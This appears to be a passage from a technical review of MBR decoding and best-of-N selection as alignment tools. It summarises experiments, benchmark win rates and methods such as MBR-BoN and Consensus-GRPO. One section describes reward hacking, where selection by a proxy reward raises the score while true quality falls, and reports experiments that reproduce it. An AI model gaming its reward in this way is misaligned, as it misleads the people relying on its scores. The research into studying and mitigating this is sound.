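Open-ended tasks also raise a problem when MBR selects a single output. Good translations of a sentence mostly resemble one another, but good replies to a request can differ completely, so the most central text may be a compromise that nobody wants.

*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates this with a customer whose new router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks for either steps to fix it or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidates, two give steps, three are emails and one mixes both. Ordinary MBR with BLEURT selects the mixture, which has something in common with every other candidate but breaks the instruction.

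To measure how often MBR is pulled off center in this way, they built 3,000 sets of responses with known groups. One third of the sets each contained 25 single sentences, 25 paragraphs, 25 lists and 25 tables in reply to the same instruction. In the other sets, the groups were conversational replies that differed in emotion or purpose. They checked whether the response MBR chose from the whole set was the one it would have chosen from that response's group alone.

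This was true in only 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT. A miss can still give a good answer, since the second most central list may be almost as good as the first. The groups were artificial and equal in size, so the figures do not show how often a real model's samples split this way.

Eikema and colleagues tested three changes to the utility function. The simplest sets any utility below a threshold to zero, so responses very different from a candidate no longer affect its score. The second sorts the responses into clusters and applies MBR within the largest. The third reduces the utility between responses that differ in structure, using embeddings trained to detect such differences. All three made MBR choose the best response within a group more often.

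They then tried these methods on real prompts, with 30 samples from OLMo 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model. Another language model judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on MT-Bench. These are the win rates:

| Benchmark | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
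| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, two turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The largest gain, 13.7 points for the cut-off, was on a benchmark with only 80 first-turn questions, so it amounts to 11 more wins. The cut-off did slightly worse than ordinary MBR on the other two tests. Clustering improved all three results, but each by less than four points.

If compromises between groups were the main problem, these methods should help most on prompts with the most varied responses. Eikema and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no clear trend. Their router example shows that the medoid can be the wrong choice, but the benchmark results do not show that this happens often or that avoiding it explains the gains.

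## Selection as an alternative or a complement to fine-tuning

Choosing which of a model's samples the user sees can be an alternative to fine-tuning for alignment, since it leaves the weights unchanged. Selection can also complement fine-tuning by supplying its data or training signal. The two uses need separate evidence, because a rule too slow to run on every query may still be worth running once to build a training set.

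### The case for leaving the weights alone

In their alignment paper, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues argue for best-of-N sampling with a reward model as an alternative to fine-tuning. They say that developers need not retrain the language model when preferences change, that selection has beaten fine-tuning in several earlier studies, and that it works on black-box models, whose weights the user cannot change. They do not make this argument for plain MBR.

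Selection saves only part of the work of retraining, because new preferences still require an updated reward model. It also requires generating N responses per query instead of one. On an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-center GPU, generating 128 responses took 134 seconds, while computing the reward scores took 0.1 seconds and the MBR scores 2 seconds. Fine-tuning is done only once, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. Selection therefore makes most sense when preferences change often or queries are few.

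The claim about performance relies on other researchers' work. In their own decoding experiments, Jinnai and colleagues compare selection rules with one another, not with a fine-tuned model. Selection also cannot return a response that the model never samples, a limit that training does not have.

A selection rule that needs only the texts, such as ordinary MBR, can be used with a black-box model. Model-based MBR also needs the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. The user still has to pay for all N responses, and the model is no safer for anyone who queries it without the selection step.

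### Agreement without preferences

Plain MBR favors responses that are typical of the model, which helps only if typical responses are close to good ones. If a model complies with a dangerous request in 90 of 100 samples and refuses in the other ten, MBR will tend to choose one of the 90, because the refusals resemble few of the other samples.

Ichihara and colleagues compared MBR with best-of-N sampling under five different reward models, using a sixth, Eurus, as the judge. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, MBR's win rate against best-of-N was between 13.0% and 42.8%, depending on the reward model. The win rate of a randomly chosen sample was between 3.0% and 30.3%. MBR was therefore better than choosing at random, but worse than best-of-N with even a mediocre reward model.

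Preferences can also enter through the utility function. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a study independent of Jinnai's group, used Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade responses, as its utility function. The model takes the prompt, a scoring guide, a candidate and a reference, and scores the candidate from 1 to 5. It can also grade without a reference, which allowed a comparison with best-of-N using the same judge.

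The table shows the average change in win rate relative to greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. The averages cover five Llama models, with 30 samples per prompt.

| Selection rule | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MBR with the judge as utility | +3.62 |
| Best-of-N with the same judge | +1.74 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.33 |
| MBR with text embeddings | −1.42 |

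So MBR can do worse than no selection if its utility function measures quality poorly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge grades better when it has a reference, and that averaging over many references reduces the effect of its mistakes. But MBR also used far more computation, making 870 calls to the judge per prompt, compared with 30 for best-of-N.

### Reward hacking and reward-weighted MBR

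Best-of-N sampling has the opposite weakness, because it selects responses by the reward model's score alone. It can choose a response whose score is too high, and drawing more samples makes this more likely. This problem is called reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it should measure falls.

Jinnai and colleagues reproduced the effect by treating one reward model, trained on 9,600 AlpacaFarm comparisons, as the true preferences. They trained smaller "proxy" models on 1,000 to 4,000 of the same comparisons and used them to choose the responses. As the number of samples grew, the true score rose and then fell. With limited training data, the decline began after 32 samples.

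In an appendix to the adaptive MBR paper, Jinnai and Ariu tried combining rewards with agreement by weighting each reference by its reward:

score(h) = (1/N) · Σ_i u(h, y_i) · R(y_i)

A candidate scores well if it resembles highly rewarded responses. One mistaken reward matters less than in best-of-N, because it is only one term in each candidate's average.

A test of reward-weighted MBR on AlpacaEval used 128 samples per prompt from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The SHP-Large reward model supplied the weights, and a different reward model, OASST, scored the outputs. Reward-weighted MBR scored higher than best-of-N, while MBR without rewards scored lower. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one language model and one pair of reward models.

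The rule also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves their order and the gaps between them unchanged, but it adds a multiple of the plain MBR score to each candidate's score, which pulls the choice toward the output that plain MBR would select.

### MBR-BoN: adding agreement to the reward

The later method, MBR-BoN, keeps the candidate's own reward and adds its MBR score, multiplied by a weight β:

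score(y) = R(x, y) + β · (1/N) · Σ_i u(y, y_i)

With β at zero, this is best-of-N sampling. As β grows, it approaches plain MBR.

The earlier answers A, B and C had MBR scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.63. Suppose the reward model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. C is selected when β is below about 0.59. At β = 0.3, it scores 0.79 to A's 0.74. Above that threshold A is selected, and at β = 1 it scores 1.30 to C's 1.23. B is never selected because A scores higher on both measures.

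Switching from C to A is an improvement if the reward model overrated C, but if C really was better, MBR-BoN rejects a good answer because it is unusual.

### Why the MBR score measures closeness to the model

RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference policy, the model before training. Jinnai and colleagues show that the MBR score can serve the same purpose. Their Proposition 1 uses the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another.

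Suppose a rule always returns the response y. All of its probability sits on y, while the sample spreads the probability equally over N responses. There is only one way to turn the first distribution into the second, which is to move a share of 1/N from y to each response. With minus the utility as the distance between two texts, as in the medoid view of MBR, the total cost is

W(y) = −(1/N) · Σ_i u(y, y_i)

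This is minus the MBR score, so the response with the highest MBR score is the one closest to the sample.

The result is exact, but it measures only how close a single response is to N samples, not to the model's full distribution. Drawing a response at random would match the reference policy most closely, while always returning the most central response loses all of that policy's variety.

RLHF normally uses KL divergence as its penalty, and Jinnai and colleagues tried that too. For a rule that always returns y, the divergence is −log P(y | x), so the penalty favors probable responses. With a large β, the rule picks the most probable sample and has the same problems as MAP decoding. The penalty also doesn't account for similarity in meaning, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as unrelated texts.

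The size of the penalty is another problem. For one prompt, it ranged from 627 to 5,870 across 128 responses, so even a small β can make it outweigh the reward. The paper also argues that KL divergence is hard to estimate from few samples, but that cannot explain the poor results here, because the model gives the probability of each response directly.

The gains over best-of-N were marginal. When Ichihara and colleagues repeated the test with five reward models on three datasets, tuning selected the smallest available β in all 15 settings, and even then the KL version never beat best-of-N.

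### How much MBR-BoN helps

The main experiments used AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. For each prompt, Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model or the smaller Dolly, and measured similarity with sentence embeddings. They chose responses using each of three proxy reward models in turn, and used Eurus as the "gold" model, a stand-in for true preferences. On AlpacaFarm, the proxies' rankings had average correlations of 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus.

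MBR-BoN scored higher than best-of-N and plain MBR in most settings. As expected, its responses had lower proxy rewards than best-of-N's but higher gold rewards.

The comparison somewhat favors MBR-BoN, because the researchers chose β using Eurus, which was also the judge, on a separate set of prompts. This gave MBR-BoN some information about how Eurus scores outputs that best-of-N lacked. A developer would need human ratings or a better reward model to choose β, although ten prompts were enough to find a value that beat best-of-N.

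β is also hard to set in advance. On AlpacaFarm, the selected value was 0.5 for SHP-XL and 20 for OASST, although the two reward models had nearly the same correlation with Eurus. The difference probably reflects the scales of their rewards, since doubling every reward means doubling β to get the same choices. Because 20 was the highest value tested, the best setting for OASST may be higher.

The 2025 evaluation gives win rates for MBR-BoN against best-of-N, again with Eurus as the judge. The number in brackets is the proxy's correlation with Eurus.

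| Proxy reward model | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 50.2% (0.29) | 52.4% (0.38) | 62.2% (0.09) |
| SHP-XL | 49.0% (0.35) | 50.1% (0.50) | 57.1% (0.14) |
| PairRM | 50.7% (0.33) | 50.1% (0.34) | 50.0% (0.36) |
| OASST | 50.6% (0.39) | 52.5% (0.39) | 52.1% (0.37) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9% (0.62) | 49.9% (0.75) | 49.9% (0.60) |

Most of these results are close to a tie. The two large gains are on harmlessness, with proxies whose scores barely agreed with those of Eurus. SHP-Large was so poor on harmlessness that a random response beat best-of-N, with a win rate of 52.7%. Plain MBR reached 57.4%, so combining MBR with best-of-N did better than either method alone.

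MBR-BoN had no advantage with the most accurate proxy. In a similar case in the original paper, SHP-Large chose the responses and SHP-XL judged them. The two models had a correlation of 0.66, and the best β was close to zero. MBR-BoN seems to protect against a bad reward model, so a developer with a good one has little reason to use it.

A much simpler rule did about as well as MBR-BoN. Ichihara and colleagues penalized short responses by subtracting β divided by the response's length from the reward. The rule beat MBR-BoN in 9 of the 15 settings, though not in the two where MBR-BoN gained most. Some of the benefit of regularization may therefore have little to do with agreement.

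They also offer a theoretical explanation, in which regularization protects against the worst case within a set of possible reward errors. With the Wasserstein penalty, the set includes only errors that differ by a limited amount between similar responses. But the theorem applies to a version that chooses responses at random from an optimized distribution, and that version's win rates were only 49.5% to 51.2%. They did not check whether real reward errors stay within this limit.

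Neither paper used human raters. The gold model, Eurus, is itself a reward model and may have faults of its own, so these experiments show only better agreement with Eurus.

### Choosing the data for fine-tuning

Selection used to create training data runs once per training prompt instead of once per query. Jinnai and colleagues built preference pairs for DPO from 128 responses, with MBR-BoN's choice as the preferred response and the one with the lowest reward as the rejected response. Models trained on these pairs scored higher under Eurus than models trained on pairs from best-of-N, and both did better than models trained on random pairs. GPT-4o gave the same overall ranking on 300 prompts per dataset.

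A reward model scored all 128 responses in that experiment, which would be expensive to do with human labelers. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) use the diverse MBR objective to pick two responses before anyone labels them. The two should be typical of the model's output but different from each other.

The table shows how often the trained models beat the original one when evaluated with Eurus. The first four rows use the same total number of labels.

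| Responses labeled | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Four each, for half the prompts | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Eight each, for a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Two chosen by diverse MBR | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |
| All 128, for every prompt | 67.3% | 64.9% | 72.4% |

On harmlessness, labeling two well-chosen responses per prompt did nearly as well as labeling all 128. On helpfulness, it did no better than labeling more responses for fewer prompts. Without the diversity penalty, the win rate on AlpacaFarm fell to 55.3%, below that of random pairs. Two central responses tend to be alike, so a preference between them teaches the model little. The labels came from the OASST reward model, so the experiment only simulated the saving in human work.

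Wu and colleagues compare selection with training, which the MBR-BoN paper does not do. They fine-tuned two Llama 2 models to follow instructions, then sampled 12 responses per prompt and ranked them by MBR with the Prometheus judge. They paired the best and worst responses for DPO. They repeated this for three rounds, with 3,000 new prompts each time.

| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 7B model | 13B model |
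|---|---|---|
| Before DPO, greedy decoding | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Before DPO, MBR over 30 samples | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| After DPO on best-of-N pairs, greedy decoding | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| After DPO on MBR pairs, greedy decoding | 8.9% | 15.3% |

After training, the larger model did better with one response than it had by selecting from 30 before training, while the smaller model kept most of the gain from selection. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, both trained models did better than the untrained versions that used MBR. Learning from the bad responses also mattered, since training the 7B model only to imitate the best ones raised its win rate to just 6.5%.

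### Training the preference for agreement into the model

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, use the MBR score as the training signal. Their method, Consensus-GRPO, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of responses to a prompt, scores them, and makes those scoring above the group's average more probable and those scoring below it less probable. The scores usually come from a reward model. Consensus-GRPO instead scores each response by its average similarity to the group, so it needs no reward model, human labels or correct answers.

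In the example with A, B and C, the average MBR score is 0.71. Training would therefore make A more probable, B slightly less probable and C much less probable. After enough updates, the model should produce central responses on the first attempt.

The experiments used groups of up to 32 responses and BLEURT as the utility function. In translation from English to Japanese, Chinese and German, training raised the average COMET score from 0.616 to 0.719, compared with 0.711 for MBR decoding. On XSum summaries, training raised a Llama model's ROUGE score from 0.362 to 0.410, compared with 0.365 for MBR. A Mistral model gained no more from training than from MBR. Training made the two smallest models tested, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, worse at summarizing.

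The test closest to alignment was JBBQ, a Japanese set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 49.0% for Llama and from 26.8% to 34.4% for Mistral, slightly above MBR in both cases. Each question has three options, so Mistral's final score is barely better than guessing.

Training can beat MBR decoding because it changes what the model generates. It also carries a risk, because the model's responses are judged by how well they agree with its other responses. If a model gave the same answer every time, its responses would agree perfectly, however bad the answer was. Ichihara and colleagues found that scores became less varied as quality improved, and they warn that the method can train the utility function's flaws into the model.

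The computation saved by training depends on how much people use the model. MBR with 32 samples needs 32 generations and 1,024 comparisons per input, while the trained model needs one generation and no comparisons. On XSum, training and evaluation took about five hours on one GPU, and MBR took about two hours per 500 articles. Training therefore saves time overall after roughly 1,300 inputs.
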